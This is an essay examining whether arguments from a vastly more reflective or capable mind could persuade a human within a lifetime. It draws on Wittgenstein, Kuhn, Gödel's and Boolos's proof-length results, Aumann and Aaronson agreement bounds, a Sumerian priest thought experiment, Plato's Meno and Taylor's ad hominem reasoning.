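James Flynn, who studied the rise in IQ scores over the twentieth century, thought that taking hypothetical questions seriously had also changed moral argument. In a 2012 Scientific American interview, *The Flynn Effect*, he recalls arguing about race with his father, who had a mild prejudice against black people. Flynn and his brother asked him what he would think if he woke up black. Their father called it the dumbest thing they had ever said and asked whether they knew anyone it had happened to. Flynn says a modern racist would feel obliged to give a proper answer, but he could give one without changing his mind. In Flynn's example, he replies that waking up black would change him as a person, and he remains a racist. The father may also have understood the question and disliked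 what it implied. Flynn admits that he knows of no study that measures whether moral debate improved over the century.

John Stuart Mill applied a threshold of this kind to whole peoples. In *On Liberty* (1859), he says that the principle of liberty does not apply until people are "capable of being improved by free and equal discussion". Until then, he says, the best they can hope for is a ruler like Akbar or Charlemagne. He thought despotism was a legitimate way to govern "barbarians" if it aimed to improve them and succeeded. Mill had worked for the East India Company for 35 years. Critics such as Uday Singh Mehta, in *Liberalism and Empire* (1999), have argued that liberal ideas like these helped justify British rule in India.

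Mill is right that discussion requires some abilities, which babies lack. But he treats the ability as something a whole society has or lacks, and in practice the rulers decide which societies have it. Luria's villager and the young Uzbek gave opposite answers in the same conversation. The adults who imagined a distant planet would have failed a strict test a minute earlier. A ruler who stays in power as long as his subjects can't be persuaded also has little reason to try hard to persuade them. We should be equally suspicious if a far more capable reasoner told us that humanity was not yet ready for discussion.

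### Different starting premises

Luria's villager refused to take a premise on trust. In Carroll's *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles* (1895), the Tortoise accepts all the premises and still won't accept the conclusion. He picks two statements from a proof in Euclid's geometry and has Achilles write them in a notebook:

- (A) Things that are equal to the same thing are equal to each other.
- (B) The two sides of this triangle are equal to the same thing.

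It follows that (Z) the two sides are equal to each other. The Tortoise grants A and B, and asks why he must grant Z. Achilles gets him to accept C, the statement that if A and B are true, Z must be true. The Tortoise then asks why A, B and C should make him accept Z. Months later, Achilles has written down a thousand and one steps, and the Tortoise expects several million more.

Wein's *Persuading Annoying Turtles* (2020) draws the usual lesson that accepting an inference is different from accepting another statement. Someone who grants the premises of a simple valid argument but not its conclusion either hasn't really accepted that the argument is valid or hasn't fully understood the premises. In *The Idea of a Social Science* (1958), the philosopher Peter Winch concluded that learning to infer is learning to do something. So if the listener lacks a habit of reasoning, adding sentences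 to the argument won't supply it. The listener has to practise, as people do when learning to swim.

More often, people can reason but start from different beliefs. In *On Certainty*, Ludwig Wittgenstein imagines a king who grew up believing that the world began with him. The philosopher G. E. Moore had claimed to know that the earth existed long before his own birth, and Wittgenstein asks whether Moore could prove this to the king. Moore could point to old bones and old men's memories, but the king could reply that these came into existence when he did. Wittgenstein allows that Moore might still convert the king, but says it would be a special kind of conversion, in which the king came to see the world differently, perhaps because he found the new view simpler.

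Wittgenstein writes that "at the end of reasons comes persuasion", and asks the reader to think of missionaries. He uses "persuasion" for what happens when the reasons have run out, so it is doubtful whether Moore would have won the king over with reasons the king could weigh. If the king already preferred simple explanations when his ministers told him why the harvest had failed, Moore can appeal to that preference. If he began to value simplicity only when he adopted the new view, he is more like an Owen Wingrave whose family's speeches have made him want a commission.

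Yudkowsky, in *No Universally Compelling Arguments* (2008), claims more generally that for every argument, some possible mind rejects it. Minds are physical systems, so if one agrees with an argument, someone could in principle build a nearly identical one that disagrees. He imagines a little grey man inside the second mind who reverses a transistor's output at the crucial moment. Even two minds that both obey the laws of probability can disagree about the same evidence. After drawing four red balls and one white ball from a barrel, one may put the chance that the next is red at 5/7 and the other at 2/7, because they began with different assumptions about the barrel. Yudkowsky thinks removing all the listener's assumptions wouldn't solve this, because it would leave something like a rock rather than a mind.

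This is a good reply to Yudkowsky's intended audience, who hoped that any sufficiently advanced AI would discover the true morality by itself. It is a much weaker reason to give up on persuading humans. Human minds are a tiny fraction of possible minds and very similar to one another, and Yudkowsky allows that some arguments might convince every human with an intact brain. We would have to learn about the king to find out whether any argument could persuade him.

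### Outlooks that seem to have no common language

Some historical disagreements involve so many premises at once that the two sides hardly seem to be discussing the same thing. In *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), Thomas Kuhn called rival scientific theories of this kind incommensurable, or lacking a common measure. Their supporters use the same words in different senses and disagree about what counts as a good solution. For example, some people called Copernicus mad for saying that the earth moved. Kuhn thought they were not simply wrong, because part of what they meant by "earth" was something that stays still. To agree with Copernicus, they had to change what they meant by "earth" and "motion", along with much of their physics. Kuhn compared this change to a conversion and thought that neither side could prove its case to the other.

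Donald Davidson replied in *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme* (1974). If we could translate nothing that some creatures said, we would have no good reason to think they were speaking, let alone that they had a scheme of concepts different from ours. To translate most of what they said, we would have to assume that they were right about most ordinary things, and the remaining differences could just as well be differences of opinion. If a friend with good eyesight looks at a ketch and calls it a yawl, we agree with him about enough else to conclude that he uses the word "yawl" differently. Davidson also points out that Kuhn can use the language we have after a scientific revolution to explain what science was like before it.

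Davidson's argument is strong against the idea that two outlooks could have nothing in common. People who disagreed about Copernicus could still agree about the date, the weather and the position of a planet in the sky, and a speaker can start from such shared beliefs. But a speaker who can explain a view to someone may still be unable to persuade them of it. In a postscript of 1969, Kuhn agreed that people on opposite sides could learn to translate each other's theories, but added that translating a theory does not make it one's own. A historian of chemistry may talk fluently about phlogiston, the substance that burning things were once thought to give off, without believing that it exists.

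Bernard Williams, whose account of reasons began from the listener's own motives, adds that people may be unable to adopt an outlook because they couldn't live by it. In *The Truth in Relativism* (1974) and *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy* (1985), he calls an outlook a real option for a group if they could go over to it in their actual circumstances without losing their hold on reality. The life of a medieval samurai is not a real option for us, because someone today may admire the samurai's code but has no lord to serve. The change may be possible in only one direction. Williams thought that members of surviving traditional societies could take up some version of modern life, but that people in modern societies could not go back to a traditional one.

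A listener might understand every word of an argument for an outlook and still do nothing about it, because he has no way to live by that outlook. The speaker might have persuaded him that it suits the people who can. Galaxy Joe's values may be like this. An ordinary human may have no way to live as someone who cares about patterns of light between mirrors, even if the mirrors are as valuable as galaxy Joe believes.

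### Limits of the mind itself

Colin McGinn suspects that some truths are beyond us however long we study. In *Can We Solve the Mind-Body Problem?* (1989), he calls a mind cognitively closed to a theory if its ways of forming concepts can never let it understand that theory. Monkeys can understand things that rats cannot, and we can understand things that monkeys cannot. McGinn sees no reason why other minds couldn't understand things that we cannot. He believes that the link between brain and consciousness is perfectly natural, but argues that it is closed to us, because introspection shows us consciousness but not the brain, and our senses show us the brain but not consciousness. He also doesn't think we could infer the link from what we observe.

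Thomas Nagel had used a similar idea against Davidson in *The View from Nowhere* (1986). In his example, people with a permanent mental age of nine could never understand Gödel's theorem. If everyone were like that, a philosopher among them might argue that nothing could be true unless they could understand it, and he would be wrong. Nagel thinks we may be in the same position relative to some higher beings.

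David Deutsch rejects this picture in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011). He holds that people are universal explainers, able to understand anything that can be explained, and that other intelligent beings could differ from us only in speed and memory. He argues partly from computing. A universal computer can run any program given enough time and storage, and Deutsch thinks a human with tools can do whatever a cleverer mind's hardware can do. If something remained incomprehensible to us even with those tools, he says, it would be incomprehensible to everyone, and believing in such things is no better than believing in the supernatural.

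The step from computing to understanding is doubtful. A clerk with unlimited paper could work through every operation in galaxy Joe's brain and still have no idea what the mirrors were for. Deutsch can answer that the clerk is only following instructions, whereas understanding comes from guessing at explanations and criticising them, which people can do about any subject. That may be true, but the history of science cannot settle it, because we never learn of the explanations that nobody could think of.

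This debate matters less than one might expect to a listener with one lifetime and an ordinary brain. Deutsch's claim is about what people could understand given enough time and memory, and the listener doesn't have enough. The friend who loses track of a chess line at the fourth move can follow it much further by writing the moves down. Better aids and a longer life would eventually let him understand any subject if Deutsch is right, but if McGinn is right, some subjects would require a different kind of mind. The listener would find it very hard to tell which limit he had reached, because failing to understand an explanation feels the same whether it is too long or permanently out of reach.

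### The Sumerian priest

In their Forethought essay, Moorhouse and MacAskill describe their example of the priest and online privacy in one sentence and set it in 2500 BCE. Suppose he runs a temple's estate in Lagash, in what is now southern Iraq. The temple owns fields and flocks, employs weavers, and records on clay tablets how much barley each person has received. We can sort what he lacks as follows.

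| Kind of gap | What he lacks | The nearest thing he has |
|---|---|---|
| Facts and concepts | Machines that record, copy and search; a network linking strangers; companies that sell what they know about people; personal data; consent to its use | Tablets, scribes, messengers, lists of workers, property, witnesses to sales |
| Habits of reasoning | Perhaps practice in reasoning about a world he knows only from a stranger's description | Scribal exercises with invented quantities |
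| Premises | That every person, even a weaver, may keep things from the temple and the ruler | That some rooms and goods are closed to most people |
| Limits of the mind | Nothing that we know of | A brain like ours |

We shouldn't assume the priest was bad at hypothetical reasoning. A tablet from the Sumerian city of Shuruppak, which the historian of mathematics Jens Høyrup dated to about 2500 BCE in a 1982 paper, has a problem about sharing out a silo of barley at seven measures per man. The answer is 164,571 men, with three measures left over. No official ever had to feed that many men from one silo, so a teacher must have made up the problem. We don't know whether the priest ever had to solve one like it, but some people he employed probably had.

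The priest also knew about sealing things shut. Sumerian officials secured a storeroom by winding cord around a peg by the door, covering it with clay and rolling a carved cylinder seal across the clay. Nobody could then open the door without breaking the seal. By 2500 BCE, people in the region had used cylinder seals for most of a thousand years. Letters in sealed clay envelopes are a less suitable example, because tablets in envelopes became common only about four centuries later. Notes restricting a tablet to initiated readers appeared more than a thousand years after his time. Scribes of roughly his time did write some literary texts in a strange spelling, but scholars disagree about whether they meant to keep anyone from reading them.

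We might begin with the storeroom. If the priest finds the seal broken, he will be alarmed even if nothing is missing, because someone has been inside. Lagash had a long quarrel over land and water with the neighbouring city of Umma. Suppose the ruler of Umma could read every tablet in the storeroom without touching the door. He would know how much grain the temple had and when it was running short. The priest would see the danger in that without a theory of privacy.

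Next we could ask the priest to imagine a distant city with a scribe who never sleeps. Unseen by the people there, the scribe writes down everything each person buys, says and asks about. He can find any line in a moment, and he sells copies to anyone who pays. The priest should be able to follow this story, and he might well agree that a merchant in that city would be wise to keep his dealings from the scribe. By now he has grasped a fair part of the case for online privacy without having to learn about electricity.

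The priest may ask why a temple should not have such a scribe, since it feeds the women who weave for it and already lists them by name. More facts about computers won't answer him. We could say an overseer who knows everything about a widow can force her to do what he likes. That might move him, because concern for the weak existed in his world. About 150 years later Uruinimgina, a ruler of Lagash, boasted that he had promised the god Ningirsu not to leave widows and orphans at the mercy of the powerful. But this argument only gives the priest a reason to want honest overseers. Someone who believes in a right to privacy thinks the widow may keep things to herself even when the overseer is honest. The priest might never accept that, and we would have to find something else he cared about that led to it.

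This is all guesswork, since nobody can interview the priest, and a real one might have stopped listening at the storeroom. If it is roughly correct, though, we could explain why people in such a city would want privacy much more quickly than we could convince him that his weavers were entitled to it. He also couldn't live by the full modern view, because he has no internet. At most, he could conclude that online privacy would matter to people who had it. Some people today who know the internet well don't think online privacy is very important, so if we failed to convince the priest, it might be partly because the argument is weak.

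The example does support the modest claim that an argument may fail to persuade a listener in an afternoon even though the listener would accept it after long preparation. But the gap between us and the priest is mainly historical. A child of his, brought up in Leeds today, would understand passwords by the age of ten. We have no greater natural intellect than the priest, and most of us have spent little time reflecting on privacy. Moorhouse and MacAskill's claim is about a gap created by much greater intellect and millions of years of reflection.

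The priest is in one way harder to persuade than a person listening to their own reflective self. We don't speak his language or know what he cares about, while the reflective self started with the listener's beliefs and could remember giving up each one. He is easier to persuade in another way, because schools already teach ordinary people nearly everything he would need to learn, but nobody has ever taught a human the results of a million years of thought.

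## Estimating whether the argument fits into a lifetime

A keen listener might read 250 words a minute for 4 hours a day, 300 days a year, for 50 years. That comes to 900 million words, or about 9,000 books of 100,000 words each. Someone who reflected at the same rate for a million years would get through 18 trillion words. To fit all of that reflection into the listener's lifetime, the speaker would have to shorten it by a factor of 20,000.

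These figures are only an illustration, and they overstate how much a listener would read, since few people would spend their working lives on one argument. Someone who read for an hour a day for a year would read 4.5 million words, and the speaker would then have to condense the reasoning by a factor of four million. The Forethought essay also describes millions of years of reflection and a much greater intellect, which might think through far more in a minute than a person can read in one.

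### Searching and following

The listener doesn't need to hear everything, though, because most reflection is search. Suppose you need to find the two primes that multiply to give 8,633. If you try the primes in order, you will fail 23 times before you reach 89 and find that 89 × 97 = 8,633. A friend can check your answer with one multiplication. With two primes of a hundred digits each, the friend could still do the multiplication on paper in a few days, but you would fail more than 10⁹⁶ times before you reached the smaller one. Mathematicians know much better methods, but finding the factors still takes far more work than multiplying them.

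A successful argument is shorter than the search that finds it, and the difference depends on how soon the searcher notices wrong turns. Suppose each step of an argument takes 100 words, and ten continuations look plausible at every step but only one leads to the conclusion. If the searcher notices wrong turns only at the end, it has to explore every combination. Eighteen trillion words are enough to explore all the arguments of eleven steps, but not all those of twelve. The successful eleven-step argument is 1,100 words long, and the listener can read it in under five minutes.

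If the reasoner recognizes every wrong turn immediately, it tries only ten continuations per step, so the search is ten times as long as the path. The path is then 1.8 trillion words long and would take 2,000 lifetimes to read. The reasoner thought for a million years in both cases, so how long someone has thought is very weak evidence of how long they would need to explain the result.

But the five-minute argument may not satisfy the listener. A factorisation is correct whatever else you tried, so your friend doesn't need to hear about the 23 failures. Moral conclusions, though, often depend on comparison. If a reasoner favours one kind of life because all the others turned out worse, the listener will want to know what was wrong with the others. The reasoner may have needed 100,000 years to find out what was wrong with just one of them, and can't report all of that in a paragraph.

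A short answer may still exist if the reasoner later noticed what the failures had in common. The first argument found for a result is often not the shortest. In 1799 Paolo Ruffini published a nearly complete proof that no general formula using only arithmetic and roots solves equations of the fifth degree. The proof was 500 pages long, and most mathematicians ignored it. In 1824 Niels Henrik Abel proved the same theorem in six pages.

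### Conclusions with no short argument

A pessimist can answer that some conclusions have no short argument, at least for a listener who lacks certain concepts. In 1936 Kurt Gödel found that this happens in mathematics, by comparing systems of arithmetic arranged in levels. The lowest level allows general statements about numbers. The next level adds such statements about sets of numbers, the one after that adds them about sets of those sets, and so on.

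Gödel's result, now called the speed-up theorem, concerns statements that can be proved at two neighbouring levels. For infinitely many of these statements, the shortest proof at the lower level is longer than 10^n, where n is the length of the shortest proof at the higher level. The same is true if 10^n is replaced by any other computable function of n, however fast it grows. *Some more curious inferences* (Ketland, 2005) quotes Gödel's own summary, which says that moving up a level allows new theorems to be proved and also shortens infinitely many existing proofs "by an extraordinary amount".

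One example is the statement "Nobody can prove this statement from the axioms of arithmetic in fewer than a googolplex symbols". A googolplex is a 1 followed by 10¹⁰⁰ zeros. If there were a proof that short, the statement would be false, and anyone could show this within arithmetic by producing the proof, so the axioms would be inconsistent. Someone who assumes the axioms are consistent can therefore see in a few lines that the statement is true. Someone who has only the axioms can also prove it, by listing every string of symbols shorter than a googolplex and checking that none of them is a proof.

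That statement may seem contrived, since it is about its own proof. The logician George Boolos gave a more natural example in *A Curious Inference* (1987). Ketland (2025), in *Boolos's Curious Inference in Isabelle/HOL*, sets out the reasoning in full. Read as claims about the counting numbers, Boolos's five premises concern a function f and some property D:

1. f(n, 1) = 2, for every n.
2. f(1, x + 1) = f(1, x) + 2.
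3. f(n + 1, x + 1) = f(n, f(n + 1, x)).
4. The number 1 has the property D.
5. If x has the property D, so does x + 1.

The conclusion is that f(5, 5) has property D. This looks obvious, because premises 4 and 5 seem to imply that every counting number has D. But f grows extremely fast, since each row of the function repeats the operation of the row before.

| Row | What it does to x | Result when x is 4 |
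|---|---|---|
| f(1, x) | Doubles it | 8 |
| f(2, x) | Multiplies together x twos | 16 |
| f(3, x) | Stacks x twos, each the exponent of the one below | 65,536 |
| f(4, x) | Repeats the stacking | A stack of 65,536 twos |

An exponential stack of only five twos has almost 20,000 digits, whereas the number of atoms in the observable universe has about 80.

In first-order logic, one can make statements about all numbers but not about all sets of numbers. A reasoner limited to it has to work out which number f(5, 5) is and reach it from 1, using premise 5 once for each step. Boolos proved that in a standard textbook system, the number of symbols in any such derivation is at least the value of a tower of exponents made of 65,536 twos. He thought it "well beyond the bounds of physical possibility" that any creature or device could write one down.

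Second-order logic also allows statements about all sets, and there the proof takes about a page. Call a set inductive if it contains 1 and also contains x + 1 whenever it contains x. Let N be the smallest inductive set, made up of whatever belongs to all of them. The proof then runs as follows:

1. By premises 4 and 5, the things with the property D form an inductive set, so everything in N has the property.
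2. The number 5 is in N, because four steps lead to it from 1.
3. The first row of f never leads out of N, because it starts at 2 and goes up by 2 each time.
4. If one row never leads out of N, neither does the next. It also starts at 2, and premise 3 produces each later value by applying the previous row to a number already in N.
5. So the numbers of the rows that stay inside N form an inductive set, which must include 5.
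6. Therefore f(5, 5) is in N and has the property D.

The proof can be checked without working out f(5, 5). Ketland divided it into fourteen small results, and a computer program quickly verified each one.

The short proof is short almost entirely because it uses the idea of an inductive set. In *Who Finds the Short Proof?*, Benzmüller, Fuenmayor and colleagues (2022) gave Boolos's problem to several programs that search for proofs automatically. Without help, the programs failed, and no increase in computing time could have made the long proof practical. After the researchers added two definitions, one for an inductive set and one for the claim that f(x, y) belongs to the smallest such set, several of the programs found a short proof, including the intermediate results that Boolos had supplied by hand.

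One new concept can therefore shorten an argument by more than patience could make up for. Ketland's 2005 paper has a more everyday example. If 100 people each live in one of 99 houses, at least two of them share a house. Ketland reports that non-mathematicians find this kind of inference obvious, but a first-order proof that never mentions numbers or sets would probably need more than 100 million symbols. At six symbols to a word, the proof would take most of a year to read on the budget above.

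However, a listener may understand a reflective self's new concept but refuse to use it, because using it means accepting something they reject. Nominalists, who deny that numbers and sets exist, face a similar problem. Ketland argues that they have no acceptable way to explain how they know that the people share a house. The short proof uses objects they don't believe in, and they could never finish the long one.

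### How many concepts fit

If concepts save so much, the budget should include the concepts a listener can learn as well as the words they can read. Suppose a demanding new concept takes 20 hours to master. A listener could then master 3,000 of them in the budgeted 60,000 hours.

That could be enough for an enormous argument, because concepts build on one another. In *Compression is all you need*, Aksenov, Bodnia and colleagues (2026) measured this in MathLib, a large library of mathematics written for a computer proof checker. They compared each entry's length as written with its length after replacing every defined term by its definition, down to primitive symbols. The written length was about the same whether an entry rested on many layers of definitions or few, but the expanded length roughly doubled with each layer. The longest entry expanded to about 10¹⁰⁴ primitive terms. A mathematician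 can read that entry because she has learned the definitions beneath it one layer at a time.

Mathematics may be an unusually favourable case. Aksenov and colleagues argue that the mathematics people discover and value is a tiny part of all valid deduction, and that it differs from the rest in how well it compresses. In one of their models, a proof is a string of symbols whose order matters, and some strings shrink by no more than a fixed factor even with a large stock of abbreviations. Human mathematicians rarely meet arguments like that because they could not have found or followed them. A reasoner with a million years and a much greater mind might find them regularly.

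If the reasoner's conclusion depends on a few powerful ideas, a patient teacher may be able to convey it in a year, but if it depends on weighing a billion unrelated considerations, new vocabulary won't shorten the argument much. We don't know which kind of argument moral reflection produces. The history of ethics offers little help, since all of it comes from people with short lives and ordinary memories.

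### Agreement without explanation

Boolos's listener accepts all the premises and lacks only a concept. People who have the same concepts may still disagree because they know different things. A branch of mathematics that began with the game theorist Robert Aumann suggests that they don't need a very long conversation to reach agreement, even if one of them knows vastly more.

Aumann's 1976 theorem is about ideal reasoners called Bayesians. A Bayesian starts with a prior, which assigns a probability to every way the world might be, and revises these probabilities by fixed rules as evidence comes in. Suppose two honest Bayesians, Alice and Bob, started with the same prior but have since seen different evidence. Suppose also that each knows the other's estimate of the chance of rain, each knows that the other knows it, and so on without end. Aumann proved that their estimates must then be equal.

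They don't reach this point at once. If Alice announces 70 per cent and Bob had thought 40, he can infer that she has seen some sign of rain, even if she doesn't say what. He revises his estimate and announces it, which gives Alice a reason to revise hers. Scott Aaronson reports in *The Complexity of Agreement* (2005) that such exchanges don't take absurdly long. He had suspected that they might, which would have explained why honest and rational people go on disagreeing.

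Aaronson proved that Alice and Bob need at most 1/(δε²) messages to bring their estimates within ε of each other with probability at least 1 − δ. They need at most 64 messages to come within 25 percentage points with a probability of 75%, and at most 1,000 to come within 10 points with a probability of 90%. The bound does not depend on what either of them knows, so it is the same whether Bob is a neighbour or a reasoner with a million years of evidence.

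The proof tracks the average of a person's squared estimate over all the situations that the prior allows. This average cannot exceed 1, because estimates lie between 0 and 1. As long as Alice and Bob have a probability of at least δ of being more than ε apart, each message raises the average by more than δε², so there can be at most 1/(δε²) such messages.

Alice and Bob can agree and still be wrong. Aaronson counts only the messages they need to reach agreement, and *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) lists as an open question when the estimate they settle on is roughly correct. Bob is also deferring to Alice, because he treats her figure as evidence and the theorem holds even if he has no idea what it is based on. Aaronson's formula therefore gives an upper limit on how long deferring takes, and an explanation might take far longer.

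Real arguments don't go like this. Aaronson imagines that Bob puts the chance of useful quantum computers by 2050 at 5 per cent, and Alice tells him she puts it at 90. If both were Bayesians with a common prior, Alice should expect Bob's new estimate to be 90 per cent on average. Few people would expect that in a real argument.

### What fails across a real gap

Aaronson concluded that the common prior was the assumption to give up. He writes that Sunday school partly gives five-year-olds their priors, rather than leading them to update a shared prior over the possible religions. The economists Tyler Cowen and Robin Hanson had argued the opposite, that if two people's priors differ because of their teachers or friends, we can go back to a time before those influences, when the priors were the same.

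A person and their reflective self would seem to be the best case for Cowen and Hanson's argument, because they were once the same person, but the theorem doesn't account for the gap that reflection creates between them. If the reflective self had only gathered evidence since then, the two would have a common prior, and a short exchange of estimates could bring them close together. But the reflective self spent most of the million years thinking. The theorem assumes ideal Bayesians, who have already drawn every conclusion that follows from what they know and so would learn nothing from a million years alone in a room. Reflection may also change what a person cares about, as ten years in the choir changed the woman who had joined for company.

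Alice and Bob must also be estimating the same thing. They both mean the same thing by "rain", and they would give the same answer if they knew all the facts. But if there are no moral facts independent of what people value, a speaker and a listener might agree about every fact and still disagree about which future is best. Exchanging estimates would not help them, because they would be correctly answering different questions.

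Bayesian reasoning also takes a lot of computation. If 10,000 yes-or-no facts are relevant, the listener has to keep track of 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ possible states of the world. Aaronson devised a way for limited reasoners to imitate the ideal conversation, and the computation required does not depend on the number of facts. But it grows exponentially with 1/(δ³ε⁶), which is 262,144 even for the loose agreement that needed 64 messages. He describes the procedure as impractical.

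Later researchers have relaxed some of these conditions. *Tractable Agreement Protocols* (2024) offers efficient methods that make no assumption about how likely different situations are. But people usually need to agree on what to do as well as on a number. In *Computationally Efficient Collaborative Communication Via Regularity-Based Coarsening* (2026), two agents keep telling each other which action they expect to be best until they agree. Reaching agreement this way can take an arbitrarily large amount of communication, even in games of low complexity.

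*Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment* (Nayebi, 2025) drops the common prior because we can't expect an AI to share one with every human on every task. Instead, a human and a robot exchange estimates until they have ruled out so many possibilities that some single prior fits the beliefs of both. They can then use Aaronson's method. The number of messages this may take grows in proportion to the number of possible states of the task. If 100 yes-or-no facts describe the task, there are about 10³⁰ states, and nobody could exchange that many messages in a lifetime. The bounds become exponentially worse when the reasoners are limited and the messages are noisy.

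These figures are upper bounds, and a better method might need far fewer messages. For two agents and one question, Nayebi proves only a tiny minimum amount of communication. But that minimum rises in proportion to the number of separate questions, so the argument is less likely to fit into a lifetime if an ethical view has as many free parameters as Moorhouse and MacAskill think.

Even Nayebi's framework makes the strong assumption that Alice and Rob each know what the other would know in any given situation, or can at least sample the other's beliefs. Without this, Alice could not tell what to infer about Rob's evidence from his estimate. But if a listener could sample the beliefs of a mind millions of years ahead, they would have little need for the conversation.

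People with different priors can even move apart after seeing the same evidence. *Change My View* (Freeborn, Alikhani and Sicilia, 2026) cites the September 2018 US Senate hearing where Christine Blasey Ford testified that Brett Kavanaugh, a Supreme Court nominee, had assaulted her, and he denied it. Before the hearing, 42 per cent of Americans were unsure whom to believe. Days later, only 22 per cent were unsure, but 73 per cent of Democrats believed Ford and 74 per cent of Republicans believed Kavanaugh.

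Freeborn and colleagues explain how this can happen without anyone being irrational. Evidence often affects a conclusion through an intermediate belief, such as whether a source is reliable. Suppose Ann thinks a source is 50 per cent likely to be reliable and Ben thinks 10 per cent. Both then learn something that is four times as likely if the source is reliable as if it is not. Ann should move to 80 per cent and Ben to about 31, so the gap between them grows from 40 points to 49. Five independent pieces of such evidence would bring both above 99 per cent, so in this case more evidence would eventually bring them close to agreement.

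It may not work when more beliefs are involved, because the same evidence can push rational people in opposite directions. For example, two people might hear that their reflective selves prefer galaxy Joe's mirrors to a world of happy puppies. One is confident that long reflection improves judgement, so she concludes that the mirrors are probably wonderful. The other suspects that long reflection drives people mad, and he takes the preference as further evidence of this. Every strange conclusion his reflective self reports will strengthen his suspicion, so it would do better to start with his views on reflection.

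## Arguing from what the listener already accepts

People who argue about values usually start from something the other person already believes. A woman who wants her father to stop driving might talk about the children who play in his street, because he loves children and doesn't care about accident statistics. The best-known demonstration of this method uses geometry, where it is easier to see what each person contributed.

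### The boy and the square

In Plato's *Meno*, Socrates questions a slave boy who has never studied geometry. Socrates draws a square with sides of two feet, and the boy works out that its area is four square feet. Socrates then asks how long the sides of a square with twice that area, eight square feet, would be. The boy says four feet. When Socrates draws that square, the boy sees that it holds four of the original ones and so has an area of 16 square feet. He tries three feet, gets nine, and then admits that he doesn't know.

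Socrates has told the boy that he can point to the line if he would rather not give a number. Socrates now puts four of the original squares together and draws a diagonal across each, so that the diagonals enclose a tilted square in the middle. The boy doesn't understand when Socrates asks how big it is, so Socrates asks easier questions. Each diagonal cuts a square in half. The tilted square contains four of these halves, and the original square contains two. The tilted square is therefore twice as big as the original, and its side is the original's diagonal.

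Socrates thought of the diagonal, drew it, told the boy its name and chose the order of the questions. Benjamin Jowett, who translated Plato, wrote that the boy is "made to acknowledge" the result. The boy would not have found the side by his own method of trying numbers, because its length is √8 feet, or about 2.83, and no fraction exactly equals that. Looking for a line instead of a number helped him in the way the idea of an inductive set helps with Boolos's inference.

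But the boy checked the answers himself. He could multiply three by three, and he saw that nine was not eight. If Socrates had suggested a wrong line, the boy could have caught the mistake by counting. Socrates also says that the boy's new opinions are like a dream, and that the boy will need to be asked the same questions many times and in different forms before he really knows the answer.

In ethics, a listener can rarely check a suggestion by counting. Someone who agrees at every step of a moral argument may see that each step is right, or may just be following a skilful questioner.

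### Showing that a change of view is a gain

In *Explanation and Practical Reason*, the philosopher Charles Taylor argues that moral arguments rarely need a proof from premises that everyone must accept, so the lack of one doesn't make moral argument hopeless, as many people conclude. He recommends what he calls ad hominem argument, by which he means appealing to what a particular person is already committed to and could not clear-headedly give up, not insulting them.

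Taylor's hardest case is a Nazi. He points out that Nazis did not openly reject the rule against killing innocent people. They claimed that their victims were not really human, had committed terrible crimes, or were a mortal danger to others. One can refute these excuses without first proving that murder is wrong. Taylor admits that people deeply committed to such ideas may not listen, but he thinks one can still show by reason that they are mistaken.

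Taylor takes a further idea from Alasdair MacIntyre. We can compare two views by asking whether moving from one to the other is a gain in understanding, without measuring both against a neutral standard. Aristotle's followers believed that nothing moves unless something is moving it, and they never found what kept a cannonball going after it left the cannon. Later physicists held that steady motion needs no explanation. This removed the problem of the cannonball and explained why the earlier search had failed. An Aristotelian could not give an equally good account of returning to the older view.

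Sometimes supporters of the old view see no problem with it. Before Galileo, scholars studied nature partly to discover how human beings should live in a meaningful universe. They could have replied that building better machines was beside the point, but they also knew, like everyone else, that understanding a thing often helps people use it. Defenders of the old outlook couldn't explain why the new physics gave people far more power over nature than they had thought possible.

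In ordinary life, Taylor says, we more often show people directly that they have made a mistake. Joe is unsure whether he loves Anne, because he resents her and has vaguely assumed that nobody can resent a person they love. Once he sees that people can resent those they love, he is sure he loves her. Pete, the eldest child in his family, is always angry and screams at his parents. He comes to see that he has been acting as if the eldest were owed more than the others, a principle he would never have defended. Neither needs a theory of love or fairness to know he has made progress.

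This makes the speaker's task easier, because she only has to show that her view is better than the listener's present one, not that it is the final truth. But if Pete's parents really had been treating him unfairly, a sympathetic social worker might still have persuaded him that he had only felt entitled as the eldest, and he might have felt just as relieved. Physicists can check their view against the cannonball instead of relying only on their feeling that a confusion has lifted. Pete would need a similar check, such as what his brothers and sisters saw.

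Knowing which values a person professes also isn't enough. Klincewicz (2016), in *Artificial Intelligence as a Means to Moral Enhancement*, criticises a proposal by Julian Savulescu and Hannah Maslen for an AI adviser that would ask users to weight each of their values from 0 to 1. He imagines John, who gives justice a weight of 1 but does not report a policeman for abusing a Chinese person, because he thinks Chinese people don't count. Advice based on John's values wouldn't change him. Taylor would have the speaker ask John to defend that exception. Klincewicz prefers a program that argues from moral theories such as Kant's, and he hopes that people's sometimes excessive trust in machines would make it more persuasive. But if John changed his mind because of that trust, he would be deferring to the machine.

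MacIntyre applies the idea to whole traditions in *Whose Justice? Which Rationality?* (1988). A tradition, in his sense, is a long argument among people who share texts, examples and standards of success. It is in crisis when it stops making progress by its own standards. To recover, its members need new ideas that solve the problems, explain why the tradition got stuck, and preserve enough of its old beliefs for it to remain the same tradition. Sometimes only a rival tradition can explain the failure, and then the members of the tradition in crisis have reason, by their own standards, to admit that the rival is better. But they can find this out only if some of them learn the rival tradition as thoroughly as a child learns a first language. MacIntyre's model is Thomas Aquinas, who knew the philosophies of both Augustine and Aristotle this well.

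### The argument over votes for women

The campaign for women's suffrage is a good test of these ideas. In 1867 John Stuart Mill, as a member of the British Parliament, proposed replacing the word "man" with "person" in a bill that extended the vote. He lost by 196 votes to 73. His opponents didn't deny that women were human beings or that human beings mattered. In Taylor's account, people in the opponents' position say that women would have a claim to equality, but that unfortunately nature has given women another role, or hasn't made them strong or clever enough.

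Mill replied to such exceptions in *The Subjection of Women* (1869). He argued that nobody could know what women were naturally capable of, because nobody had seen them except under men's control. He added that no law was needed to stop women doing what they were unable to do. Opponents then had to defend narrower exceptions. In 1889, 104 women signed a public appeal against giving women the parliamentary vote. They welcomed women's work on school boards but said that Parliament dealt with the army, the navy and heavy industry, in which women took no part. A supporter of suffrage could answer that male clerks took no part in them either but could vote. After women in New Zealand won the vote in 1893, people could also look at what happened there.

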